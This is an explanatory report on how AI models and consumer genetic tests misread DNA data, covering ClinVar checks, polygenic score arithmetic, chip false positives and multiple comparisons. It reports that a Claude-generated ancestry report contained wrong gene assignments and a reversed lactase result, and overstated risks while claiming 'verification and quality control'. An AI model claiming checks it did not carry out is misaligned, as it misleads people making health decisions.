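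The study also includes one of the few tests of recent agents. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, both with web search, for the current ClinVar classifications of variants from the posts. Claude was right for 69 of 84 variants, and GPT-6 Astra for 53 of 74. GPT-6 Astra declined to answer for 17 and was wrong for four. A simple program that queried ClinVar directly was right for 83 of Claude's 84 variants and 73 of GPT-6 Astra's 74. Claude did better than the program at finding the classification on the date of the test, getting 49 of 79 right compared with the program's 18, because the program relied on a single submission.

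The researchers had GPT-4o mini draft messages to the people who had written the posts, but did not send them. A clinician reviewed 30 drafts and found that 27 stated the change in classification correctly, but judged only 15 fit to send. Common faults were going beyond the evidence and not fitting the person's situation.

### Weak evidence presented as settled

An agent that reads the literature has to judge whether a paper's evidence is strong enough to use. Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) tested this in *CGBENCH* with decisions from ClinGen, a US programme whose expert panels review genes and variants. They gave eight models a paper and one criterion and asked whether the paper met it. The experts had judged the criterion met in 43% of cases. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered yes in 66% to 68%.

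GPT-4o recognised 80% of the criteria that the experts considered met, but it also accepted more than half of those they had rejected. A model that accepts too much evidence will tend to sound more certain than the experts, but it will not always exaggerate the danger, because some of the criteria count towards a variant being benign.

The models also had trouble prioritizing evidence. In a separate task, the experts recorded an average of 1.3 pieces of experimental evidence per paper, while the four models tested extracted between 2.3 and 3.4. Even when GPT-4o chose the right category for a piece of evidence, an automated judge found that its explanation matched the experts' only 49% of the time. That figure rose to 70% after the researchers showed the model 30 examples, which suggests that part of the gap came from unfamiliarity with how the experts write.

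*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026), written by the developers of a variant interpretation system, reports a more recent, informal test of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on rs6983267, a variant associated with colorectal cancer. All three gave confident answers that mixed established facts about a nearby cancer gene, MYC, with claims about which proteins attach to the DNA at this exact position. None of the answers mentioned that the claims about protein attachment need their own evidence. The test covered only one variant, and the paper describes the result as an observation rather than a benchmark.

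### Newer models read reports better than they estimate risks

Early chatbots did fairly well on factual questions about genetics. *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, a review of the chatbot's first year, cites a test in which ChatGPT answered about 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly, about as well as the human respondents. It also describes a cystic fibrosis case in which ChatGPT set up the right equations for a family's risk but got the arithmetic wrong.

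Most chatbots now answer general questions about genetic testing well. Shin, Shin and colleagues, in *An analysis of AI platforms*, asked five chatbots 39 common questions on the subject, including some about BRCA and Lynch syndrome, an inherited tendency to bowel and other cancers. Two cancer specialists and two genetic counsellors graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. On a scale from 1 (accurate and comprehensive) to 4 (completely inaccurate), four of the chatbots averaged between 1.4 and 1.6, and the fifth, Reddit Answers, averaged 2.4. None of the questions required the chatbots to interpret a particular person's variants.

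*Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast on the records of 150 real couples. The cases concerned thalassemia, a group of inherited anaemias common in southern China. Each model had to interpret the test reports, estimate the risk to future children, predict how ill an affected child would be, and give advice. Six senior counsellors scored the answers out of 5, and two other counsellors completed the same cases for comparison.

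All the models except Gemini matched the human counsellors at interpreting the reports. All four models scored lower than the counsellors on the other three tasks, although ChatGPT averaged 4.81 for risk estimation. The graders identified 145 severe errors, meaning errors that could mislead a medical decision. Only three were in report interpretation, compared with 40 in risk estimation and 76 in predicting the severity of illness. ChatGPT made six and DeepSeek made 61. The graders could tell which model had written each answer, which may have influenced the scores.

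Every severe error involved alpha-thalassemia, alone or combined with beta-thalassemia. The inheritance of alpha-thalassemia shows why reading a result is easier than working out the risk to children. People normally have four alpha-globin genes, two on each copy of chromosome 16. Someone with only two may be missing both from one chromosome or one from each. Suppose their partner is missing both from one chromosome. If they are too, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting no alpha-globin genes, which is usually fatal before or soon after birth. If they are instead missing one from each chromosome, no child can lack all four genes, but each has a one in two chance of having only one, which causes a milder, lifelong anaemia. A model could correctly count two missing genes in both cases and still give the parents the wrong risk.

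The study is limited evidence about consumer DNA files because the models received complete clinical reports, had no access to databases or other tools, and estimated risks to children rather than to the person asking. Zhong and colleagues also do not separate errors that exaggerated the risk from those that understated it.

### A report that Claude wrote from a consumer file

In January 2026, Claude produced an AncestryDNA report in 12 minutes, and the person who commissioned it published the results as glia.ca's *Personal DNA Analysis Report* (2026). The report contains several of these errors and shows how a few small ones can combine into a worrying document. One report is not enough to establish how often Claude makes mistakes, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

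Claude apparently wrote its own table of about 60 variants for the job instead of querying a public database. Of the 25 rsIDs that appear in the report, it put 23 in the right gene or region, which fits the idea that models remember famous variants well. The other two were wrong:

- **rs4994** appears under ACE, a gene that affects blood pressure. It is actually in ADRB3, which researchers have mainly studied in connection with obesity. Claude described it as the ACE "insertion/deletion", a stretch of 287 letters that people either have or lack. A genotype of A/A is impossible for a variant of that kind. One of the catalogue numbers for the real ACE variant is rs4646994, which ends in the same three digits and may explain the confusion.
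- **rs1726866** appears under CLOCK, as a sign of whether someone is a night owl. It is in TAS2R38, a bitter taste receptor gene. Claude correctly assigned another variant in the same gene to bitter taste a few lines earlier.

Claude also reversed the meaning of the lactase variant. People with the A/A genotype at rs4988235 can usually digest milk, but Claude's report called this result "likely" lactose intolerance. Confusing the two DNA strands would not explain the mistake, because the letters on the opposite strand would be C and T. Claude then suggested dairy alternatives or lactase supplements and used the supposed intolerance as evidence about the person's ancestry.

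Claude named T as the risk allele for rs13266634, a variant in the diabetes gene SLC30A8, but the risk allele is C. The person had one copy of each allele, so the error did not change the "moderate" risk label. Someone with two copies of T would have been labeled "high risk" despite having the safest genotype.

According to glia.ca, Claude labelled a genotype "high risk" if it had two risk alleles and "moderate risk" if it had one, regardless of how much the variant raises the risk or how many people have it. Claude therefore labelled the genotype T/T at rs10811661, near the genes CDKN2A and CDKN2B, "HIGH RISK" for type 2 diabetes.

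Among people of European ancestry, about 83% of the copies of this variant are the risk allele, T. Large association studies put the odds ratio at about 1.2 per copy. Treating that as a relative risk, which slightly exaggerates the effect, gives the following results:

| Genotype | Share of people | Risk compared with C/C | Risk compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C | 0.17 × 0.17 = 3% | 1.00 | 26% lower |
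| C/T | 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 28% | 1.20 | 12% lower |
| T/T | 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% | 1.20 × 1.20 = 1.44 | 6% higher |

The average risk, weighted by the share of people with each genotype, is 1.36 times the risk for C/C. The risk for T/T is 1.44 times the risk for C/C, which is about 6% above average (1.44 / 1.36 = 1.06). The "HIGH RISK" label therefore applies to the 69% of people who have this slightly raised risk. If 30% of the population developed type 2 diabetes in their lifetime, just under 32% of people with T/T would develop it.

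The result depends on the population. In East Asia, T makes up about 55% of copies, so about 30% of people would have T/T. With the same odds ratio, their risk would be about 17% above average, still far below what most readers would take "high risk" to mean.

The report flags three other variants for type 2 diabetes. The same calculation, with approximate European allele frequencies and the odds ratios from the first large genome-wide studies in 2007, gives these figures:

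| Gene or region | Genotype | Claude's label | Share of people | Risk compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPARG | C/C | High risk | 76% | 3% higher |
| CDKN2A/B | T/T | High risk | 69% | 6% higher |
| IGF2BP2 | T/G | Moderate | 42% | 5% higher |
| SLC30A8 | T/C | Moderate | 42% | 5% lower |

About half of people of European ancestry have both "high risk" genotypes. Multiplying the four figures gives a risk about 9% above average. The report's summary describes this as "increased genetic susceptibility" and recommends regular screening. The list of variants that Claude checked also includes TCF7L2, but the report gives no result for it. TCF7L2 has the strongest known effect on type 2 diabetes of any common variant, so its result could outweigh the other four.

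Claude's explanations were sometimes more accurate than its labels. Under the red "HIGH RISK" heading for PPARG, it wrote that the genotype is common and "represents typical risk". It labelled the most common APOE genotype "PROTECTIVE" against Alzheimer's disease, then explained that the genotype carries an average risk. The methods page correctly shows that a 30% increase on a baseline risk of 1% gives a risk of only 1.3%. But none of the diabetes entries includes a baseline or an odds ratio, so readers could not do this calculation for their own results.

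The report put three variants under the heading "high risk". Claude itself described the risk from one as typical. Another is the T/T genotype, with a risk 6% above average, and the third is the variant that Claude assigned to the wrong gene. Yet according to the methods page, Claude completed "verification and quality control".

### Genes for worrying and empathy

Claude's report also makes claims about personality. It describes COMT as the "Worrier/Warrior" gene and associates one allele with greater sensitivity to pain and the other with better performance under stress. It links a variant in OXTR, the gene for the oxytocin receptor, to empathy, social skills and optimism. These claims come from a large body of published research that has mostly failed to hold up.

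Before genome-wide studies became affordable, researchers usually picked a "candidate gene" whose function seemed relevant and tested it in a few hundred people. COMT was an obvious choice because it makes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the variant in the report, rs4680, does change how well the enzyme works. The inference from this change to a difference in personality is weak.

Small studies can detect only large effects, and common variants almost never have large effects on behaviour. Researchers could also test many traits and publish only the ones that seemed to show an effect. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, a variant that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any one trait. Across 20 independent traits, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Genome-wide studies test about a million independent variants, so they use a threshold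 a million times stricter. They also usually require the result to appear again in a second group of people.

Most of the old claims failed to replicate in large samples. Border and colleagues (2019) examined 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression, including COMT, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, the genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes chosen at random. Bakermans-Kranenburg and van IJzendoorn (2014) pooled earlier studies of the OXTR variant rs53576 and found no significant overall effect on social behaviour. Some later pooled analyses did find an association with empathy or sociability, but it was so small that knowing a person's genotype would barely help predict either trait.

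A few early findings, such as the link between APOE and Alzheimer's disease, have held up because the effect is large enough to show up in small studies. A model therefore has to check whether large studies have confirmed a claim, rather than dismiss it just because it is old. According to glia.ca, the report included only variants with associations replicated in several genome-wide or other large studies, a standard that the claims about COMT and OXTR do not meet.

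Searching the literature may not correct this kind of error. The original positive studies are still available and often have more memorable titles than the large studies that failed to confirm them. An agent that searches for "rs53576 empathy" will find many supporting papers. If it counts them instead of weighing the size and quality of the studies, it may become more confident in a claim that is probably wrong.

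## Errors about polygenic scores

A polygenic score adds up many small genetic effects, which avoids presenting each one as a separate warning. But companies often report the score as a percentile, and a model can't turn a percentile into a probability of disease without several facts that are not in the DNA file.

### How researchers build a score

The sum is simple, but choosing the variants and weights is harder. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so one variant that affects a disease can make dozens of its neighbours appear to affect it too. A score that included them all at full weight would count the same effect many times.

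Researchers often keep one variant from each group of correlated neighbours and drop variants with weak statistical evidence, according to *When Genetics Meets the Mediterranean Diet Across Metabolic Diseases* (2026). Other methods keep nearly all the variants and adjust their weights to account for the correlation. Folkersen, Pain and colleagues describe a free website that calculates scores from consumer DNA files in *Impute.me* (2020). They found that a schizophrenia score with 558,406 variants predicted better than one with 93.

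Researchers compare a person's polygenic score with other people's by calculating the same score for a reference group and measuring how many standard deviations the person is from the group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone 1.645 standard deviations above average is at the 95th percentile, meaning they score higher than 95% of the group.

An agent that only lists the risk variants in a file tells the customer very little. Folkersen and colleagues looked up 139 variants that the online database SNPedia linked to schizophrenia. All 25 patients and all 39 healthy people had at least one risk variant. When the researchers counted only the variants that SNPedia rated more important, 20 of the 25 patients still had one, but so did 33 of the 39 healthy people.

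Some professional reports have a similar weakness. *Genotype-derived interpretive categories of drug response in 908 pharmacogenomic reports* (2026) describes genetic reports on Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes. Of 475 records, 428 carried the label "Increased" for diabetes risk. Almost all of the other 47 had a score of zero, so in practice "Increased" meant having at least one risk variant. These patients already had diabetes, but the rule would probably give most healthy people the same label.

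### From percentile to probability

A percentile is a rank, so being at the 95th percentile for a disease does not mean having a 95% chance of developing it, although some readers take it that way.

The conversion needs two more figures: the average risk and how steeply the risk rises with the score. Researchers usually report the second as a ratio per standard deviation. A ratio of 1.6 means that each extra standard deviation multiplies the risk by 1.6. If that holds across the whole range and the scores follow a bell curve, risks in the population have what statisticians call a log-normal distribution, and a person's risk is:

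risk = average risk × exp(*z* × ln *r* − (ln *r*)² ÷ 2)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average score and *r* is the ratio. Suppose the average lifetime risk is 12% and the ratio is 1.6, whose natural logarithm is 0.470. For a person at the 95th percentile:

- 1.645 × 0.470 = 0.773
- 0.470² ÷ 2 = 0.110
- exp(0.773 − 0.110) = 1.94
- 12% × 1.94 = 23%

At the 5th percentile, *z* is −1.645, the multiplier is 0.41 and the risk is 5%.

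| Percentile | Risk compared with the average | Risk if the average is 12% | Risk if the average is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.41 times | 5% | 0.4% |
| 50th | 0.90 times | 11% | 0.9% |
| 90th | 1.64 times | 20% | 1.6% |
| 95th | 1.94 times | 23% | 1.9% |
| 99th | 2.67 times | 32% | 2.7% |

A person with the median score has a slightly lower risk than average because a few people with very high risks pull the average up. The second term in the formula corrects for this. A model that leaves out that term would multiply 12% by 2.17 and give a risk of 26% at the 95th percentile.

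The 23% figure assumes that the 12% comes from people of the customer's sex and similar ancestry, and covers the right period. It also assumes that the ratio of 1.6 holds for people like the customer, and that the customer is typical in other respects, such as family history and smoking. The formula treats 1.6 as a relative risk. If it is an odds ratio, as published figures often are, the risk at the 95th percentile is about 21%.

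For very common diseases, the formula can give a risk above 100%. If the average risk is 50%, for example, it gives 134% at the 99th percentile. Researchers avoid this by modelling the odds instead of the risk.

A model can also mistake a group's average risk for the risk of someone who barely falls within the group. In this example, people in the top 10% have an average risk of 25%, but someone at the 91st percentile has a risk of 20%. Studies often report the group's average, which overstates the risk for most people in the group because a minority with very high scores raises the average.

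Even a theoretically ideal polygenic score would put the top 1% of people at about four times the average risk of breast cancer, or five times the average risk of prostate cancer. An answer is almost certainly wrong if it puts someone at ten times the average risk of either disease based on a polygenic score.

### Matt Hancock's 15% risk

In March 2019, Matt Hancock, then the UK health secretary, announced the results of his polygenic test. The company Genomics plc had calculated his risk of 16 diseases, according to MIT Technology Review. Hancock said he was "surprised and concerned" to learn that he had a 15% risk of prostate cancer by age 75. He also said the test "may have saved my life".

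Doctors and geneticists objected, and the BBC's *Hancock criticised over DNA test 'over reaction'* noted that the average lifetime risk for UK men born after 1960 was 18%. Horton, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, use the case to illustrate the common mistake of comparing a result with zero risk instead of the average risk. A 15% risk sounds alarming to someone who assumed his risk was near zero.

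The comparison with 18% is also misleading, because it makes Hancock's risk look lower than average. The 15% was his risk up to age 75, while the 18% was a lifetime risk, and many men develop prostate cancer after 75. The charity Progress Educational Trust compared his result with an average of 11%. Hancock said his risk was about 50% higher than average, which implies an average of 10%. Depending on which average is used, his result meant four or five extra cancers by age 75 for every 100 men like him. If his risk stayed above average by the same proportion for life, his lifetime risk would be about 25% to 27%.

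Hancock also described himself as in the "worst 10 percent". That rank is consistent with a risk 50% above average, although it sounds worse. If a score has a ratio of 1.45 per standard deviation, someone at the 90th percentile has 1.5 times the average risk. A top-tenth result is also unremarkable in a test for 16 diseases, as Genomics plc (2019) acknowledged in its press release. If the scores were independent, 81% of people would have at least one such result.

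The company and its critics disagreed about how useful such results are. Genomics plc argued that scores could help health services decide when to start screening. It calculated that the 3% of women with the highest scores for breast cancer have the same risk at 45 as a typical woman at 55. Horton and colleagues accepted that scores may help divide a population into higher- and lower-risk groups, but thought they were rarely useful for predicting disease. Both can be right, because changing the screening age for thousands of women may prevent some deaths even if the score is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them.

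In a later trial, BARCODE1, doctors invited men with scores in the top 10% for an MRI scan and biopsy, and found prostate cancer in 187 of the 468 they examined, or 40%, according to I.M. Matters (2025). This doesn't establish that Hancock's risk was 40%, because the men with cancer had a median age of 64, while he was 40, and biopsies also find slow-growing cancers that might never have caused symptoms. The trial did not examine men with lower scores, so it can't show how much of the 40% was due to genetics.

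BARCODE1 also shows how a percentile depends on the reference group. The researchers calculated scores for 6,393 men, and 11.7% were in the "top 10%", which is too many to be chance. The cut-off must have come from a different group. The men in the study may have scored higher because those with a family history of prostate cancer were more willing to volunteer.

### Different predictions from the same DNA

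The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether genetic testing companies agreed with each other. For *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (2010), it bought ten tests from each of four companies, at $299 to $999 per test, and sent each company two DNA samples from each of five donors.

American Medical News (2010) published ten of the comparisons, and the companies disagreed at least partly in all of them. Two companies rated a 48-year-old man's risk of prostate cancer as average, one as below average and one as above average. In five of the ten, at least one company rated the donor's risk above average and another rated it below. These were selected examples, so they do not show how often the companies disagreed overall. MM+M reported that the GAO's Gregory Kutz told Congress that "identical DNA samples yield contradictory results".

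Polygenic scores now use far more variants than companies used in 2010, but scores for the same disease can still give the same person conflicting results. When researchers calculated 48 published scores for coronary artery disease in the same group of people, 84% of the people had at least one score in the top fifth and another in the bottom fifth. Even two scores that predicted the disease equally well across the population agreed only moderately on individuals' risk.

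Two polygenic scores for the same disease can both be accurate on average and still disagree. Each captures a different part of the inherited risk, along with some statistical noise. Among people to whom one score assigns a 20% risk, about 20% may develop the disease, and the same may be true of the other score, even though the two scores assign that risk to different people. If two scores have a correlation of 0.65, only about 43% of the people in the top tenth of one are also in the top tenth of the other.

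"High risk" labels are unstable because they depend on which polygenic score is used. *Precision Medicine in Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* reports that Misra and colleagues (2025) compared 57 scores for coronary artery disease and found that who fell in the top 10% varied widely between scores. Combining several scores into one greatly reduced the instability. An agent that picks one score from a public catalogue could therefore tell a person they are at high risk when an equally good score would not place them in that group.

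A person's rank can also change as research improves. *Characterising the Stability of Polygenic Risk Scores* (2026) tracked people's rankings for bipolar disorder, major depression and schizophrenia across four successive releases of association data and found widespread changes. A percentile in an old report may have been a reasonable estimate when the company calculated it, but a newer score could give a different one.

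Even a single score has a margin of error, because researchers estimate the weights from limited data. For a lung cancer score, only 17% of the people in the top tenth had a 95% confidence interval entirely within it. Labelling the top 10% as "high risk" also exaggerates small differences. With the figures used earlier, someone at the 89th percentile has a risk of 19% and someone at the 91st has a risk of 20%, but only the second person would get the label.

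### Missing variants

A consumer chip reads only some of the variants in a typical score. Software can estimate many of the others from nearby variants, using other people's complete genomes as a reference. Without this step, called imputation, scores calculated from raw data files can be badly wrong.

Folkersen and colleagues tested polygenic scores on people whose diagnoses they already knew. When they kept only the variants on one company's chip and skipped imputation, the scores retained about half their predictive strength. When they mixed data from 23andMe, AncestryDNA and MyHeritage, as a website that accepts files from all three would have to, the scores retained almost none. The loss was less severe on another measure, the chance that the longer schizophrenia score would rank a random patient above a random healthy person. That chance fell from 69% to 58%, where 50% is no better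 than guessing. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 25 schizophrenia patients and 39 healthy people of European ancestry.

With imputation, the results were much more consistent. The researchers processed one person's MyHeritage and AncestryDNA files, and the two sets of scores for 1,468 traits had a correlation of 0.933. Most of the remaining disagreements involved scores based on only a few variants, where losing one makes a large difference.

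A program that treats missing variants as zero copies can produce badly wrong scores. For example, an invented score might use 100 variants, each with a weight of 0.05 and an average of one copy per person, so the average total is 5. If a file includes only 60 of the variants and the program counts the rest as zero, an average person gets a total of 3. If both versions of each variant are equally common, the standard deviation is about 0.35, so this person appears to be almost six standard deviations below average, which should happen to fewer than one person in 100 million.

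### Ancestry

Most association studies have involved mainly people of European ancestry, and scores from these studies work less well for other people. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate problems: accuracy falls as a person's genetic distance from the study population increases, and average scores differ between groups for reasons that may be unrelated to disease risk.

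A polygenic score's accuracy falls in other populations partly because many of its variants are only markers. People in the original study tended to inherit these markers along with a variant that affects the disease. In another population, the marker and the causal variant may be inherited together less often, so the marker's original weight no longer fits.

The shift in averages can cause a false alarm. Suppose a group's average score is one standard deviation above the European average, but its average disease risk is the same. A typical member would be at the 84th percentile of a European reference group. With an average risk of 12% and a ratio of 1.6, the formula would give that person a risk of 17% instead of 11%.

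Programs can correct for this by comparing people with others of similar ancestry or by adjusting the scores statistically. Kleman and colleagues warn that the adjustment can also remove real differences. In their test, a standard method removed all the group differences from a score for skin pigmentation, a trait that does differ genetically between populations.

Correcting the average does not restore the lost accuracy. If the ratio is 1.6 in Europeans but only 1.2 in the customer's population, the customer's risk is 16% rather than 23% at the 95th percentile, and 9% rather than 5% at the 5th. A model that uses the European ratio would therefore overstate high risks and understate low ones, even with the correct percentile.

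### What a model must know

A raw data file contains only a small part of the information that a model needs to turn a score into a probability.

| Information | In a raw data file? |
|---|---|
| The person's genotypes at the variants in the score | Some of them |
| The variants and weights that make up the score | No |
| Reference scores that use the same variants | No |
| The person's ancestry | Not stated, but software can estimate it |
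| The rise in risk per standard deviation in people of similar ancestry | No |
| The average risk for the person's age, sex and country over a stated period | No, although the file reveals the person's sex |
| Family history and other risk factors | No |

An agent can go online for some of the information it needs to estimate disease risk from a polygenic score. The PGS Catalog, a public database, lists the variants and weights in published scores, and the 1000 Genomes Project provides DNA data that can serve as a reference group. Only the user can supply their age and family history. If the user gives only a percentile from a company's report, the model can't give a reliable probability without also knowing which score the company used and how well it predicts the disease.

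### How language models are likely to go wrong

No published study appears to have tested how well language models explain polygenic scores. The likely errors are therefore inferred from how the scores work, from related tests and from individual cases.

One such case began when the cardiologist Eric Topol said on a podcast that people could use Claude or OpenAI's models to work out their polygenic risk from a 23andMe or AncestryDNA file. In *Polygenic Risk Score for Coronary Artery Disease "At Home"*, Brunelle describes trying this with advice from Claude Opus 4.5. He ran the calculations on his own computer to avoid sharing his DNA, and gave Claude the output. His score was 3.43 standard deviations below the European average. Claude told him he had "very low genetic risk", lower than about 99.97% of the reference population.

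Claude converted the figure correctly, since only about 3 people in 10,000 should score that low. But such an extreme result should have prompted it to check the calculation, as Brunelle realised. His commands calculated his score and the reference scores separately, without limiting both to the variants they shared, and that alone could have produced the result. This was one person's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

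Current models can easily do the arithmetic in the conversion formula, so most of their errors probably come from the inputs. A model might apply a figure for the whole top 10% to someone who is barely in it, or use an average risk for the wrong period, as Hancock's critics did. It might also report one published score without mentioning that other scores give different results. An agent could calculate several scores and report the range, but nobody has measured how often agents do this without being asked.

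The model then has to explain how uncertain the result is. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how models describe risk, giving the models the exact summary figures did not improve their choice of words. A model given the margin of error in a polygenic score might therefore still describe the uncertainty badly.

A second chatbot may not catch these mistakes. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

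## False alarms when an agent searches a whole DNA file

The errors described so far mostly begin with a variant that the person really has. An agent that searches a whole DNA file can raise a false alarm in two other ways. The file may list a dangerous variant because the laboratory misread the DNA. The agent may also check so many variants that some seem, by coincidence, to explain the person's health, even if the data are correct.

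### Why chips misread rare variants

Software reads a site on a genotyping chip by comparing the fluorescent signals from many people and grouping together those with the same genotype. The groups for a common variant each contain plenty of people and are easy to tell apart. But when a variant is very rare, almost everyone is in one group, and a single carrier looks much like a noisy measurement.

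In *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants*, Weedon, Jackson and colleagues (2021) compared chip results with sequencing for 49,908 UK Biobank participants, treating the sequencing as correct. Sequencing confirmed about 99% of the chips' positive results for variants found on more than 1% of chromosome copies in the population, but only 16% of 4,757 positive results for variants found on less than 0.001%.

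The chips also covered 1,139 pathogenic variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2. They reported at least one in 889 participants, and sequencing confirmed 37 of these results (4.2%). The rate was this low largely because of one bad chip, which the laboratory used for only 4,037 people. It reported a harmful BRCA variant in 17% of them, and nearly all of those reports were wrong. On the main chip, 32 of 189 positive results were right, so about five in six were still false.

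Cancer records showed the same pattern. The odds of a BRCA-related cancer were 4.05 times higher in people whose sequencing showed a harmful variant, but only 1.31 times higher in people with a positive chip result, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

### How many positive results are true

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are true. It depends on both how common the variant is and how accurate the test is.

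Suppose one person in a group of 100,000 has a certain variant. A chip detects it in that person but also wrongly reports it in 5 others. Six people get a positive result and one of them has the variant, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. The chip's result is still correct for 99,995 of the 100,000 people, so a company could truthfully advertise the test as more than 99.99% accurate, even though a customer with a positive result would probably not have the variant.

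The general formula is:

PPV = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of people who have the variant, *s* is the share of those people whom the chip detects, and *f* is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly reports as having it. If the chip detects every carrier and *f* stays at 5 per 100,000, the PPV falls steeply as the variant becomes rarer:

| People with the variant | True positives per 100,000 | False positives per 100,000 | PPV |
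|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |

Real chips also miss carriers. The main UK Biobank chip detected only about 30% of the very rare variants. With that detection rate, the PPV for the variant carried by 1 in 100,000 people would drop from 17% to 6%.

Family history can reverse the conclusion. If a customer's mother has the variant, the customer has a 50% chance of having inherited it. Among 100,000 such customers, there would be 50,000 true positives and two or three false ones, so the same line in the file would almost certainly be right. An agent that doesn't ask about relatives can't tell these two situations apart.

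The number of false positives also grows with the number of sites tested. If a chip tests 10,000 rare harmful variants and wrongly reports each variant in 5 of every 100,000 people, customers will have an average of 0.5 false positives each. If the errors are independent, about 39% of customers will have at least one.

### False positives in customers' files

The UK Biobank chips were not consumer products, so Weedon and colleagues also looked at 21 customers of 23andMe who had published both their chip data and their sequenced genomes. In known disease genes, the chips reported 47 rare pathogenic single-letter variants, and all 47 were wrong. They also reported 34 insertions and deletions likely to cut a protein short, and 25 of those were wrong. Twenty of the 21 people had at least one false positive. The files date from 2012 to 2019, and newer chips may do better.

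Some of these errors were clearly implausible. One reported variant causes severe epilepsy in early infancy. Another, in the gene ABCC8, causes dangerously low blood sugar from birth, and the chips reported two copies of it in nine of the 21 people. An agent could catch errors like these by asking whether the customer had ever had the disease. That check would not work for the variants falsely reported in MSH2 and MSH6. Such variants greatly raise the risk of bowel cancer, but a healthy adult could have one and not yet be ill.

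Testing companies often run extra checks on the variants in their health reports, but not on the thousands of other rare variants an agent reads when it searches the whole raw data file.

*False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) covers 49 patients who had taken such findings to a doctor. Between 2014 and 2016, their doctors sent samples to the clinical laboratory Ambry Genetics for confirmation. Of 43 variant results the laboratory checked, it confirmed 26 and found that 17, or 40%, were false.

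As expected, a larger share of the positive results were false for rarer variants. Three BRCA variants are unusually common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, about 1 in 40 of whom carries one. Ambry confirmed all 13 results for these variants, but the patients' eight results for other harmful BRCA variants were all false. *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* likewise reports false-positive rates of up to 69% for harmful BRCA variants other than the Ashkenazi ones.

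A real variant can also be harmless. Of the 26 confirmed results, four were for benign BRCA variants and one was for a variant of uncertain significance. So only 21 of the 43 results were for variants that were both real and harmful, and four of those 21 were for a variant that causes cystic fibrosis, a recessive disease.

Raw data or interpretation services had labelled eight variants "increased risk", but Ambry classified seven of them as benign and one as uncertain. One of the eight, a BRCA2 variant, appears in about 24% of copies of the gene in the population, so roughly 42% of people have it. Acting on the label would mean warning all of them about breast cancer.

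One patient's report contained both kinds of mistake. The patient's doctor was investigating Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and the patient brought in an interpretation service's list of five "mutations" in two relevant genes. A clinical test of 22 genes found nothing. One of the five variants was harmless, and the patient did not have it. The other four were in stretches of DNA with no proven link to the disease.

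The 40% figure does not apply to customers in general. The sample was small and included only people whose doctors thought the result worth checking. Tandy-Connor and colleagues also worked for Ambry, which sells confirmatory tests. Still, people do act on unconfirmed results. *False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* reports that some had surgery or other care after a consumer test suggested a potentially fatal heart condition.

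An agent may run into chip errors more often than a person browsing the file would. The obvious way for it to look for health risks is to match every line against ClinVar and keep the pathogenic variants. Most of those are very rare, and chips read very rare variants much less reliably than common ones, so the search favors results that are more likely to be wrong. A consumer raw data file usually doesn't show how clear each signal was, so the agent can't look up which results are doubtful, but it can warn that any rare pathogenic result from a chip needs confirmation. No published study appears to have measured how often agents give this warning.

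### Why a search always finds something

Sequencing avoids most chip errors, but perfect data would not prevent false alarms. A coincidence that is unlikely in one comparison becomes likely across many, which statisticians call the problem of multiple comparisons. If 5 million variants had no effect on a disease, about 250,000 would still appear to affect it at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so genome-wide studies use a much stricter one.

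An agent searching one person's genome usually applies no threshold. It looks for a variant in any gene that someone has linked to the person's symptoms, and such matches are easy to find. If each of 50 genes had an independent 20% chance of containing a variant that some paper connects with illness, an average person would have ten of these variants, and only about 1 person in 70,000 would have none. Finding several is therefore almost no evidence that they explain the symptoms, because healthy people would usually have several too.

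The agent can also adjust its explanation to fit the variants it finds. Bipolar disorder, for example, might involve sleep, inflammation, dopamine or stress, so a variant in almost any gene active in the brain or immune system could become part of the explanation. The agent will find more matches if the person describes more symptoms.

### A persuasive story that fell apart

*Vibe analyzing my genome* (Bloom, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a search. Bloom has bipolar disorder and is very sensitive to many drugs, and he hoped his genes would show whether to focus on treatments for sleep rhythms or for inflammation. Nucleus Genomics had sequenced his genome, and he had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 analyse the files through a coding tool. He knew little genetics, but he estimated that about a dozen hours with the models produced as much analysis as a geneticist would in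 weeks.

Bloom and the models started with about 50 genes that might be relevant, and the list grew to around 100. They sorted the genes into five groups, including inflammation, the body clock and drug metabolism, and Bloom had variants in every group. One seemed to disable a gene that connects inflammation with the brain, and another affected a gene central to the body clock. Bloom wrote that his entire life made sense at last.

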